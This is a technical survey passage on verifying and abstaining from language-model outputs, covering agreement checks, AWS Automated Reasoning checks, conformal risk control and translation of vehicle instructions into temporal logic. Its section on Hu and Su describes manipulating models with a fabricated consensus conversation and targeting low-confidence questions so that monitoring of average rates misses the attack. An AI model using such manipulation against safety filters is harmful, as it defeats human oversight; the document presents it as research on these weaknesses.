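*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agreement detects wrong translations. Of its 950 translations, 260 produced the same solver verdict as a reference translation but were not logically equivalent to it. The paper scored each method by how well it ranked faithful translations above unfaithful ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The solver's verdict alone scored 0.5, agreement among five samples scored 0.863, and a model trained to check translations scored 0.961. The results support comparing the translations themselves, as ARc does, rather than only the verdicts, as LINC does. They also mean that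 agreement misses some errors that a trained checker can find.

### Checking the rules with concrete examples

A research system called Semantic Self-Verification does test the formalized rules. Raza and Milic-Frayling describe it in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*. A model translates a logic puzzle into a program for a solver and, for each constraint in the puzzle, produces one example that should satisfy the constraint and one that should violate it. The solver then checks whether the program treats both examples correctly.

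One puzzle requires that Stacy repair no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation might require only that there be at least one type they don't both repair. The example "Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions" exposes the mistake, because the faulty translation would still allow it. If the program passes every example and some checks on its form, the system marks its answer as verified. Otherwise it tries to fix the program or generates another. If no attempt passes, it still answers but marks the answer as unverified.

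Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the system on five sets of reasoning problems. Coverage here counts only verified answers, and the datasets' labels determine precision:

| Dataset | GPT-4 coverage | GPT-4 precision | GPT-3.5 coverage | GPT-3.5 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | 21.7% | 94.0% | 0% | undefined |
| FOLIO | 25.0% | 98.0% | 1.5% | 100% |
| LogicalDeduction | 43.7% | 100% | 0% | undefined |
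| PrOntoQA | 66.0% | 100% | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| ProofWriter | 75.2% | 98.7% | 16.2% | 94.8% |

After the researchers corrected labels they found to be wrong, GPT-4's precision was 100% on all five datasets. On AR-LSAT, which comes from law school admission tests, they confirmed the corrections against the original answer key. But the system verified only about 50 answers there, so its true error rate could still be almost 6%.

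With the weaker GPT-3.5, coverage collapsed but precision stayed high.

Generating several candidate programs raised coverage on AR-LSAT from 10.9% to 23.1%. The examples can also be wrong. In a sample of failed verifications, the program alone was wrong in 53.3% of cases, the example alone in 10% and both in 23.3%. When the program and the example contain the same mistake, the answer can still pass verification. In one GPT-3.5 case, both turned "Fiona is quiet" into "Fiona is not quiet".

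The precision figures are not directly comparable with ARc's. A logic puzzle states all its constraints in a short text, while a refund policy may place an exception several sections away from the rule it modifies. An example that tests one constraint at a time could also miss a conflict between two rules, such as the one in the Ryanair policy. ARc's own policy tests are a closer equivalent. They can use the solver to generate scenarios, but a person must decide the right verdict.

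### Recovering refused answers

An and colleagues say the low recall means "more deferrals, not more failures". They suggest recovering refused answers by correcting the policy model or revising the answers.

They tested the first on the Ryanair policy, using 62 test cases. Several hours of human work on the policy model raised right approvals from 11 to 20, and recall from 25.0% to 45.5%, and eliminated both wrong approvals. Unlike a change in the agreement threshold, this improved safety and recall together. The evidence is limited because only about a third of the cases were held out, so the people vetting the policy could have fixed problems that the other cases had already revealed. Twenty approvals without an error are also compatible with a true selective risk of up to about 14%.

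For the second, they used vetted policies from six businesses. Whenever ARc returned anything but Valid, a language model revised the answer using ARc's feedback. After three rounds, the share of Valid answers had risen from 9% to 46%. Success within five rounds depended strongly on the original verdict:

| Original verdict | Became Valid within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
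| NoTranslations | 40.0% |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

Satisfiable answers are relatively easy to repair because the feedback identifies the missing condition. In the park example, the chatbot could say that $35.40 is enough if the visitor buys 15 credits. Repair failed for three quarters of the answers that ARc set aside because the translations disagreed. An and colleagues found that correcting the policy model, for example by adding a missing variable or merging two that overlap, worked better for these answers.

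The gains were smaller on ConditionalQA, where the share of Valid answers rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

All these percentages count answers that ARc itself approved. Revision may correct an answer, but it also gives a wrong answer more chances to pass. In the main test, ARc approved 1.8% of unacceptable answers. If an answer stayed wrong through ten revisions, and each of the eleven versions had an independent 1.8% chance of approval, ARc would approve one of them 18% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are neither independent nor always wrong. Still, a soundness rate measured on single submissions doesn't automatically apply to answers revised until they pass.

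An and colleagues therefore had other judges assess the final ConditionalQA answers. Their figures imply that an ensemble of three model judges rejected about 43% of the answers ARc had approved. A judge using prompts from FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that tests whether answers stay faithful to a source document, rejected about 26%.

These rejections are weak evidence that ARc was wrong, because the judges also reject many good answers. In the main test, the FACTS judge failed to approve 29% of acceptable answers, so it could have rejected 26% of ARc's approvals even if all were right. The model ensemble approved only about a third of acceptable answers.

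The 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable provide a clearer test. After up to ten revisions, ARc approved an answer to one of them. The model ensemble approved answers to nine when it supplied the feedback and decided when to stop. The FACTS judge approved answers to all 14. A strict filter seems much better than a lenient one at rejecting bad answers over repeated attempts, although 14 questions are too few for a reliable error rate.

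### What customers see now

Despite the promise of mathematical guarantees, AWS acknowledges in its current documentation that the translation step may contain errors, and it describes the confidence threshold as a choice between coverage and accuracy. With three translators, a threshold of 0.9 requires all three to agree and a threshold of 0.5 requires two. AWS recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort, after improving the variable descriptions.

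AWS's treatment of disagreement has also become more detailed. Its older *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* said only that content below the threshold receives an ambiguous verdict instead of a potentially wrong one. Now the ambiguous finding can appear alongside definite findings about other translations of the same text, so a developer who looks only for a Valid finding could miss the disagreement. The overall result avoids this problem because it takes the most severe finding.

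ARc also leaves blocking to the customer's application. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service only returns findings, and the application decides whether to show the answer, revise it or ask the user a question. AWS even allows the application to show Satisfiable answers with a warning that they may be incomplete. An application that does this has a higher joint risk than the published figures, because those count only Valid as an approval. AWS Greenlight, a newer service in preview, does block actions. Pogorelec's (2026) *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that a language model drafts rules for AI agents, people approve them, and the service stops tool calls that violate them.

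Even a Valid verdict may cover only part of an answer. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". ARc might approve this if the policy model has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The findings will probably list the fake note as untranslated text, and AWS tells developers to treat such text as a warning.

The documentation also describes a fidelity report, which ARc creates when it extracts a policy. The report scores how much of the source document the rules represent and how accurately they do so, and links each rule to the statements that support it. The first score roughly measures rule coverage, which the soundness rate leaves out. Both scores could miss the Ryanair problem, because each of the two rules matches a statement in the document. A separate quality report can flag conflicts between rules, but only if ARc extracted both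 rules.

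## Conformal abstention: setting the agreement threshold from data

AWS lets customers choose how many of ARc's translations must agree, but they can't tell from that setting what error rate to expect. In conformal abstention, the designer first chooses an acceptable error rate, then uses a set of questions with known answers to determine how much agreement to require. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method for language models that answer questions.

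### From repeated answers to a score

The generators here are repeated runs of one model on the same question. For each answer, the system counts how many of the others match it. It returns the answer with the most matches, or "I don't know" if that answer has fewer matches than a threshold. The highest threshold, which requires all the other answers to match, is the unanimity rule.

Two answers can mean the same thing but look quite different. One test question lists where Jennifer was during the day and asks when she could have gone to the library. The reference answer is "1pm to 4pm", while the model wrote a paragraph of reasoning that ended with the same times. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore have the model itself rate, from 0 to 10, how similar two answers are given the question. A pair counts as a match if its rating is above a cut-off.

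Comparing every pair takes many extra calls to the model, so the experiments use a version that needs fewer. The model generates one main answer without randomness and ten more with randomness. The match count is the number of the ten that match the main answer. A second score, the expected match count, comes from prompting the model once for that number. It averages the possible replies, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, so it can be fractional. The baseline is the log-probability of the main answer, which needs no extra samples but depends heavily on the answer's length.

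### From labelled examples to a threshold

Suppose the company with the expense policy builds an assistant that answers employees' questions about it. The company tries the assistant on 100 questions with known answers and records what would happen at each threshold:

| Matches required (of 10) | Questions answered | Wrong answers | (Wrong answers + 1) / 101 | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
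| 6 | 82 | 9 | 9.9% | 11.0% |
| 7 | 76 | 7 | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 70 | 6 | 6.9% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 61 | 4 | 4.95% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 44 | 2 | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control, a framework that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed. Each question has a loss of 1 if the system answers it wrongly, and 0 if the system answers correctly or abstains. With n labelled questions and a risk limit α, the rule picks the lowest threshold at which

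(sum of losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, the company must require nine matches. The rule then guarantees at most a 5% chance that the assistant will answer the next question wrongly.

The extra 1 allows for an error on the next question. To see why this is enough, suppose the company already knew the right answer to that question. It could then choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 101 questions is at most 5%. If the next question is equally likely to be any of the 101, its expected loss at this ideal threshold is also at most 5%. The real threshold is at least as high, because the company sets it as if the next answer will be wrong. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, which never increases the loss, so the next question's expected loss at the real threshold is also at most 5%.

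The proof assumes that the loss never rises as the filter becomes stricter. The rule can therefore set any parameter that meets this condition, such as how many readings of an instruction a vehicle controller must satisfy. The proof also assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled questions and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Exchangeability no longer holds if the company changes its policy or switches to a new version of the model, and employees can break it by rephrasing a refused question until the assistant answers.

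The formula also sets a minimum number of examples. Even with no errors, it requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so a 5% limit takes at least 19 examples. With fewer, the system has to abstain on everything. Ray's gates ran into this minimum with 18 examples. With 100 examples, the rule allows four errors, since 5/101 is 4.95%, but not five, since 6/101 is 5.9%.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 100 questions that the company might have drawn. If it draws unusually easy ones, its threshold will be too low. Some methods instead guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the chosen threshold keeps the risk below the limit, but they need more data. A system with a true risk of 5% would make no errors on 58 questions 5.1% of the time, so these methods need at least 59 error-free examples.

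### What the first experiments found

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Google's Gemini Pro on two datasets. Temporal Sequences contains timetable puzzles like the one about Jennifer, and TriviaQA contains trivia questions with short answers. They used 4,000 questions from the first and 1,000 from the second, and kept a fifth of each for testing. These are the results with the largest calibration sets, of 3,200 and 800 questions. The last column divides the joint risk by the coverage:

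| Dataset and risk limit | Score | Abstention rate | Joint risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 40.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| | Expected match count | 33.1% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 11.2% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| | Expected match count | 11.7% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| | Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
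| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 100% | 0% | undefined |
| | Expected match count | 65.3% | 7.1% | 20.5% |
| | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% | 13.6% |

Every score stayed within its limit. On Temporal Sequences, where answers can be long, log-probability needed almost twice as many abstentions as agreement to reach a similar joint risk.

The experiments also show why the extra 1 matters. With ten calibration questions and a 5% limit, the rule abstained on every question, as the formula requires. A simpler method, which picks the lowest threshold whose observed error rate is within the limit, kept answering and had a joint risk of 7.9% with the expected match count.

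An automatic judge decides whether each answer matches the reference, so the measured risks depend on its accuracy. On Temporal Sequences, the judge was Gemini Pro itself, and it misjudged four of the 100 answers that the researchers checked by hand. They calculate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one, which is as large as the stricter risk limit.

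With the match count, the rule had to abstain on every TriviaQA question at the 10% limit, because even the strictest threshold, which requires all ten samples to match the main answer, left too many errors. The reported averages suggest that at this threshold the model would have answered about 81% of the questions and been wrong on about 12% of all questions. For each of those errors, the model gave essentially the same wrong answer eleven times. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't detect an error when the model is completely sure of its answer.

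### A limit on errors per question, not per answer

Conformal risk control in this form limits joint risk, not selective risk. The difference matters most when coverage is low. With a joint risk of 5% and a coverage of 10%, half of the answers given are wrong. Selective risk can be as high as the limit on joint risk divided by the coverage, so if coverage is no higher than that limit, every answer could be wrong.

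On TriviaQA with a limit of 20%, the system using the expected match count answered 88.5% of the questions, and about 16.0% of its answers were wrong. With a limit of 10%, it answered only 34.7%, and about 20.5% of those answers were wrong. There were only 200 test questions, so the increase in the share of wrong answers may be due to chance. But the system clearly met the stricter limit by answering fewer questions, and there is no sign that the remaining answers were more trustworthy.

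*Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeRefuser, a system that decides whether a model should attempt a programming task. The model writes 64 programs and 64 test cases, and CodeRefuser groups programs that give the same output on every test. It refuses the task if no group contains a large enough share of the programs.

Some of the generated tests are invalid. If the task is to compute the nth Fibonacci number, a test might set n to a negative number, and of three correct programs, one might raise an error, another return zero and the third recurse endlessly. CodeRefuser therefore discards tests on which many programs crash or the outputs vary widely. This prevents false disagreement, but it could also remove a valid, difficult test that exposes real mistakes.

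Zhou and colleagues define a task's risk as the probability that three attempts all fail, and their system, CodeRefuser, should refuse the task if this risk exceeds a chosen limit. They describe their guarantee as a limit on the risk of failure once a task is accepted, but their formula gives refused tasks a risk of zero and averages over all tasks. It therefore limits joint risk, the probability that the system accepts a task and then fails it. In one test with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and a 20% limit, CodeRefuser refused 30% of the tasks, so about 29% of the accepted tasks could fail without breaking the guarantee. A rival score, based on the probability the model assigns to its own text, met the same limit by refusing more than 80% of the tasks. At that coverage, the guarantee would hold even if every accepted task failed.

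For the same model and dataset, fewer than half of CodeRefuser's refusals were justified by the paper's own criterion. Zhou and colleagues also report that the system transferred well when calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. That holds for three of the four models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%.

### Controlling selective risk directly

Selective risk is harder to calibrate because a stricter threshold doesn't always reduce it. If raising the threshold removes right answers and leaves the wrong ones, the share of wrong answers rises, and the proof for conformal risk control no longer applies.

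*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes several methods that limit selective risk. In 2017, Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv proposed a binary search for a threshold that keeps selective risk acceptable, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that the search can fail because the risk can both rise and fall as the threshold increases. Learn Then Test, a framework from 2021, avoids this problem by testing each candidate threshold as a separate statistical hypothesis and correcting for the number of tests. Selective generation, a later method, extends such guarantees to open-ended text.

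These guarantees require more data, because only answered questions count. In the company's example, when it required nine matches, 4 of the 61 answers were wrong. The observed selective risk is 6.6%, but the company can say with 95% confidence only that the true risk is below about 14%, and correcting for the other thresholds it tried would raise that bound. Certifying a selective risk of 5% would take at least 59 answered questions, even if none were wrong.

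Lee and colleagues' own method, ExAUL, needs no calibration set. It learns as it runs from users who mark each answer right or wrong, and it allows for an adversary who picks questions in response to its past behaviour. For every question, it draws one of 1,000 possible thresholds at random, favouring those that have performed well so far. A right answer carries no penalty. In a run of 15,000 questions with a 10% target for selective risk, the penalty is about 0.11 for an abstention and about 0.99 for a wrong answer.

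One piece of feedback can update many thresholds. If an answer has a confidence score of 0.7 and the system shows it, the system would also have shown it at any threshold up to 0.7, so the user's feedback applies to all of them. If the system abstains, it would also have abstained at any threshold above 0.7. Without these shared updates, the guarantee would take much longer to become useful.

In a simulation, one model generated questions about a series of texts, GPT-5.4 answered them, and another model marked the answers. After 15,000 questions, about 11% of the answers that ExAUL let through were wrong, compared with 19% without abstention. With its constants filled in, the theorem's upper bound on selective risk over the same period is much looser. At 95% confidence, it is about 21% even if the system answers everything, and higher if it abstains often. The bound approaches the 10% target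 only over a much longer run.

The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the feedback. In the experiments on standard question sets, the model that supplied this feedback agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time, so it disagreed with them about as often as the errors ExAUL was supposed to limit. The target applies to the whole stream of questions, so results can differ between groups. When a harder dataset supplied 80% of the questions, selective risk for GPT-5.4 was 13.8%, against a target of 10%.

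### Training the model to abstain

A developer could instead train the model itself to say "I don't know". TruthRL, for example, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Changing the reward for abstention ought to change how often the model abstains.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found that changing the reward for abstaining barely changed coverage. They trained each of three models with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and tested them on three sets of factual questions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, coverage was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% as the reward increased. On PopQA, the same model answered more questions when abstaining earned a higher reward, the opposite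 of what a developer would expect.

A threshold outside the model gives direct control, and Zhang and colleagues find little evidence that it selects answers less well than training the model to abstain. They compared TruthRL, which uses such training, with an external score based on how much sampled answers differ in meaning, applied to the original models at the same coverage. On average, the original models had got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using the external score. TruthRL still had a lower selective risk because training had also improved its answers.

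They therefore trained the models only to answer correctly and added a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. At the same coverage, this combination's average selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B; on the other two, the combination was 0.3 points worse on average. The stronger argument for the external threshold is that a designer can adjust it, and so calibrate it. Adding an external threshold to a model that already abstains on its own can only reduce coverage further.

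### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction, the older method behind conformal risk control, returns a set of possible answers that probably includes the right one. For a multiple-choice question, each option's score is one minus the probability the model gives it. The designer collects the scores of the correct options on n labelled questions, sorts them from lowest to highest and uses the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new question, the set contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

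With 99 labelled questions and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99, the score of its correct option is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct option. Researchers call this probability "coverage", but "containment rate" is less confusing because "coverage" can also mean the share of questions that receive an answer.

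Open-ended questions raise a further problem because the model's sampled answers are the only candidates, and all of them may be wrong. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) keeps questions with no acceptable sampled answer in the calibration data and counts them as failures. It first finds the smallest number of samples per question, up to a fixed maximum, that gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most α. If even the maximum isn't enough, SAFER abstains altogether at that risk level.

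Otherwise, it uses conformal risk control to remove uncertain answers from each set. A second limit, β, applies to how often this removes every acceptable answer. An acceptable answer is available with probability at least 1 − α and remains after filtering with probability at least 1 − β, so the overall failure rate is at most α + β − αβ. With both limits at 5%, this maximum is 9.75%. On TriviaQA, the measured rates for five models were between 7.7% and 8.9%. An earlier method, TRON, didn't account for questions without an acceptable sample, and in one test its failure rate was above 6% against a limit of 3%.

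SAFER abstains on either every question or none. Once it has found a workable number of samples, it returns whatever set of answers survives the filter, even for a question where every sample is wrong. These sets can also be large. With β at 10%, filtering reduced the average set for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA from 7.9 answers to 5.5, and the user still had to work out which was right.

A system can also choose between a single answer, a set of answers and abstention. The one in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) sets two thresholds by reinforcement learning. Its average "coverage" for six models was between 91.9% and 93.9%, against a target of 90%. But this figure also counts cases in which the system avoided a wrong guess by abstaining, so it doesn't show how often the user received the right answer. The system also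 learned its thresholds from rewards calculated on a test set, so the usual proof, which requires new data, doesn't apply to the result.

### Models that see one another's answers

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (September 2026), Hu and Su calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models the same questions with a made-up conversation in which several other models gave the same wrong answer. The containment rate fell from 90% to 74%. It didn't fall when the other models disagreed among themselves or were all correct.

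Hu and Su illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers. Suppose calibration produces a rule that the answer set keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.42. A model answering alone gives the correct option a probability of 0.55, so the set includes it. After reading the conversation, the model gives the correct option 0.25 and a wrong one 0.70. The set now contains only the wrong option, so it looks like the output of a confident model.

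This is dangerous for a filter that acts when the set contains a single option and otherwise asks a person. Hu and Su tested such a filter on questions where the conversation had changed the top answer from right to wrong. When they averaged the four models' probabilities, the filter acted on the wrong answer in 12% of these cases. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, it did so in 71%. Averaging helped little because all the models had received the same conversation.

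An attacker can also concentrate on vulnerable questions without knowing the right answers. When Hu and Su targeted the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident, the containment rate for those questions fell from 92% to 52%. The overall rate fell only from 90% to 86%, so an operator who monitored the average could easily miss the attack.

Calibrating the filter to a 5% limit instead of 10% reduced how often it acted on the wrong answer in the flipped cases from 12% to 1.9%. But it also reduced the share of all questions under pressure on which the filter acted without human help from 9.2% to 2.6%. A filter that collects every model's answer before any model sees the others' would avoid this particular problem, because the models would answer under the same conditions as during calibration.

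## Vehicle controllers that must satisfy several readings of one instruction

A filter that returns only the most common reading of an instruction to a vehicle may discard the one the user meant. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) makes the vehicle satisfy several readings at once and uses conformal risk control to decide how many. A language model translates the instruction into a formal rule ten times, and the system joins the most frequent versions with "and". The system then tries to build a controller, the program that steers the vehicle, for the joined rule, and abstains if it can't.

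### One instruction, two formulas

The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, which describes what must happen over a sequence of steps. "Blue" is true whenever the vehicle is in the blue region. "F blue" means the vehicle is there at some step, now or later, and "G blue" means it is there at every step. "Blue U green" means the vehicle must eventually reach the green region and stay in the blue region until then. Each formula defines a set of permitted paths.

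An English sentence can fit more than one formula. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The ban on A may apply only if the vehicle chooses C, or it may apply to the whole trip. Without the time limit, the two readings are:

- Ban for C only: F B or (F C and G not A)
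- Ban throughout: (F B or F C) and G not A

A vehicle that cuts through A to reach B satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

Such ambiguity is common even in standard test sets. An instruction to go "first" to one place and then to another may or may not forbid visiting the second place before the first. In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) found that strict and loose readings of this kind led to different formulas for 60 instructions, or 31%, across two datasets.

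### How often a single translation is right

In June 2026, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues published a benchmark of 1,475 formulas, each with four English wordings, in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. A translation counts as correct if it permits exactly the same paths as the reference formula. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69.0% correctly, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 46.7%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested. On instructions for a vehicle that moves among coloured regions, Opus 4.7's accuracy was only 48.4%.

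Newer models do better, but they still mistranslate about one nested instruction in four. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in autumn 2026 on 1,992 nested sentences about five colours, taken from the same line of work. Claude Opus 5.5 translated 74.0% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 73.3%. On two sets of simpler robot commands, their accuracy was between 88.5% and 97.2%.

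The later stages don't catch such errors. Bayat and colleagues could build a controller for 97.3% of the correctly translated instructions that their software supported, and every controller satisfied its formula. But a controller built from a wrong formula would satisfy that formula just as reliably. Their system therefore translates each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it before building the controller.

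### Joining the readings with "and"

NL2RCtrl works without that confirmation. It discards translations that aren't valid formulas, mention unknown regions or permit no path. It then groups equivalent formulas, which permit the same paths even if they look different, and ranks the groups by size. It then takes one formula from each of the top k groups and joins them with "and".

Suppose that six of ten translations apply the ban on A only to C, and four apply it throughout. With k = 1, the vehicle may cut through A on its way to B. With k = 2, it must satisfy

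[F B or (F C and G not A)] and [(F B or F C) and G not A].

Every path that satisfies the second bracket also satisfies the first, so the joined formula reduces to the stricter reading. The vehicle stays out of A, which is acceptable whichever reading the user meant. A majority vote would have dropped the stricter reading.

A path must satisfy every formula in the conjunction, so the vehicle can take only paths that all the formulas permit. As with the lists of permitted expenses, this makes the filter stricter, because a restriction that appears in only one of the joined readings still applies.

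The joined formula doesn't have to match the intended one. It only has to imply it, meaning that every path it permits is also a path that the user's rule permits. This is possible even if every translation is wrong. Suppose the user wants the vehicle to visit blue, then green, and never enter purple:

F (blue and F green) and G not purple.

One translation, "F (blue and F green)", leaves out the ban on purple. Another, "F blue and F green and G not purple", leaves out the order of blue and green. Joined with "and", the two are equivalent to the intended rule.

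If both translations had left out the ban, joining them would not have restored it. In Bayat and Jungers' tests on vehicle instructions, the top group alone implied the intended rule for 72.6% of instructions, and all the groups together did so for 82.2%. For about 17%, the joined formula was consistent but still permitted something the intended rule forbids. On a second benchmark, which used general instructions, joining all the groups raised the share only from 81.0% to 83.3%.

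More samples may not supply the missing restriction. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements five times each. Every model produced at least one correct formula for 12 of the requirements, but only two models did for the hardest.

Joining can also add restrictions that nobody wanted. If the user asks for a trip to blue and one translation is "F blue" while another is "F green", the vehicle has to visit both. This counts as a success because the joined formula implies the intended rule. The error rate therefore doesn't measure how often a vehicle makes a needless detour or avoids a road it could have used.

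### When no controller can satisfy them all

If two readings contradict each other, such as "never enter purple" and "eventually enter purple", no path satisfies both and the system abstains. Even with all groups joined, only 0.55% of the vehicle instructions produced a contradiction.

Readings can also be logically compatible but physically impossible to combine. Saha and colleagues describe an instruction to avoid one place until the robot has reached another, and then to "enter and remain there", where "there" could be either place. If the places are a green region and a blue region, one reading requires the vehicle to end up permanently in green and the other in blue. The readings don't contradict each other in the logic, which treats "green" and "blue" as unrelated statements, but the vehicle can't satisfy both because the regions don't overlap on the map.

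The system detects this when it tries to build the controller. It divides the map into a grid and converts the formula into an automaton, a machine whose states record how much of the formula the vehicle has satisfied. It then uses both to calculate the starting positions from which some strategy is certain to satisfy the formula. The system abstains if the vehicle isn't at one of these positions or if the calculation fails, for example by exceeding its computing budget. Even among the benchmark's own reference formulas, 3.4% had no controller and 8.5% took too much computation.

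### Why the loss never rises with k

Let φ be the intended formula and Φₖ the conjunction of the top k readings. Let gₖ be 1 if the system issues a controller and 0 if it abstains. Bayat and Jungers define the loss as

loss(k) = gₖ × (1 if Φₖ does not imply φ, otherwise 0).

Conformal risk control applies only if this loss never rises with k. Adding a reading can only remove permitted paths, so if Φₖ implies φ, then Φₖ₊₁ does too. The second factor therefore can't go from 0 to 1.

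The first factor needs a special rule. If no controller exists for a formula, none exists for a stricter one, but the stricter formula may be easier to compute with. The system might run out of time at k = 1 and succeed at k = 2, which could turn an abstention into an error. Bayat and Jungers therefore let the system issue a controller at a given k only if it could also build one at every smaller k.

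Calibration then picks the smallest k that meets the risk limit α, and the system always abstains if none does. The resulting guarantee is

P(the system issues a controller and the vehicle's behaviour under it can violate φ) ≤ α.

Besides exchangeability, the guarantee requires every controller to satisfy the formula it was built for. It again limits joint risk. The rate of violations may be lower than the loss, because a vehicle allowed to cross A may never do so.

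### The vehicle experiment

The test vehicle moves around a two-dimensional map with obstacles and five coloured regions. The benchmark has 4,736 instructions for 1,126 distinct formulas. Bayat and Jungers used 300 formulas for calibration and 826 for testing. They kept all wordings of a formula in the same set and averaged the loss over those wordings. DeepSeek V4 Pro translated each instruction ten times.

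In the table, a controller is wrong if its formula doesn't imply the intended one. The last two columns follow from the reported rates:

| Method | Risk limit | Readings joined (k) | Controllers issued | Issued and wrong | Issued and right | Share of issued that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2RCtrl | 10% | always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| NL2RCtrl | 15% | 3 | 84.55% | 13.49% | 71.06% | 16.0% |
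| NL2RCtrl | 20% | 2 | 86.33% | 16.40% | 69.93% | 19.0% |
| NL2RCtrl | 25% | 1 | 89.54% | 22.89% | 66.65% | 25.6% |
| One translation | none | – | 88.54% | 22.68% | 65.86% | 25.6% |

Each test result stayed within its limit. With k = 1, the system uses only the most frequent of the ten readings and was no more reliable than a single translation, so the improvement came from adding the less frequent readings.

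Requiring controllers to satisfy three readings instead of one reduced the share of instructions that received a wrong controller by 9.4 percentage points, but reduced the share that received any controller by only 5.0. The share that received a right controller therefore rose by 4.4 points. Raising an agreement threshold can't increase this share, because it only adds abstentions. An extra reading can turn a wrong controller into a right one by restricting it further, provided that an unnecessarily strict controller counts as right.

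That proviso affects the comparison with a single translation. If Bayat and Jungers require the formula to be equivalent to the intended one, the single translation's joint risk is 34.5% instead of 22.7%. This difference of almost 12 points comes from the criterion, not their method.

At the 10% limit, the system issued nothing. With 300 calibration formulas, the average loss had to be at most 9.7%, and no k from 1 to 10 achieved this. Raising k further couldn't have helped, since ten translations form at most ten groups. For most instructions they probably form far fewer, since the average was 2.28 groups in a pilot with 40 instructions.

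The same pilot suggests that some disagreement is useful. Bayat and Jungers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.3 to 0.7. The share of correct translations fell slightly, from 47.3% to 46.0%, but the share of instructions for which the conjunction implied the intended rule rose from 70% to 80%. That is a difference of only four instructions, but it fits the idea that varied mistakes are easier to repair than repeated ones.

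### Abstaining or asking instead

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement as a reason to abstain. In one test, GPT-5.2 translated instructions into signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and measured quantities, and got 48% wrong. Even when five repeated translations agreed, 37.5% were wrong. With agreement as the only score, even the strictest threshold therefore let through too many errors for calibration to certify any risk limit below 27%.

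Wang and colleagues added a second score, for which one model turns the formula back into English and another compares the result with the original instruction. Adding this score lowered the smallest certifiable limit to 4.8%, and at a limit of 10% the system accepted 34.7% of translations. The score can detect some mistakes that all five translations share, whereas NL2RCtrl cannot add anything to a formula when all five are the same. But the signal is weak. Among the translations that agreed, the score ranked a wrong one as more suspicious than a right one 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

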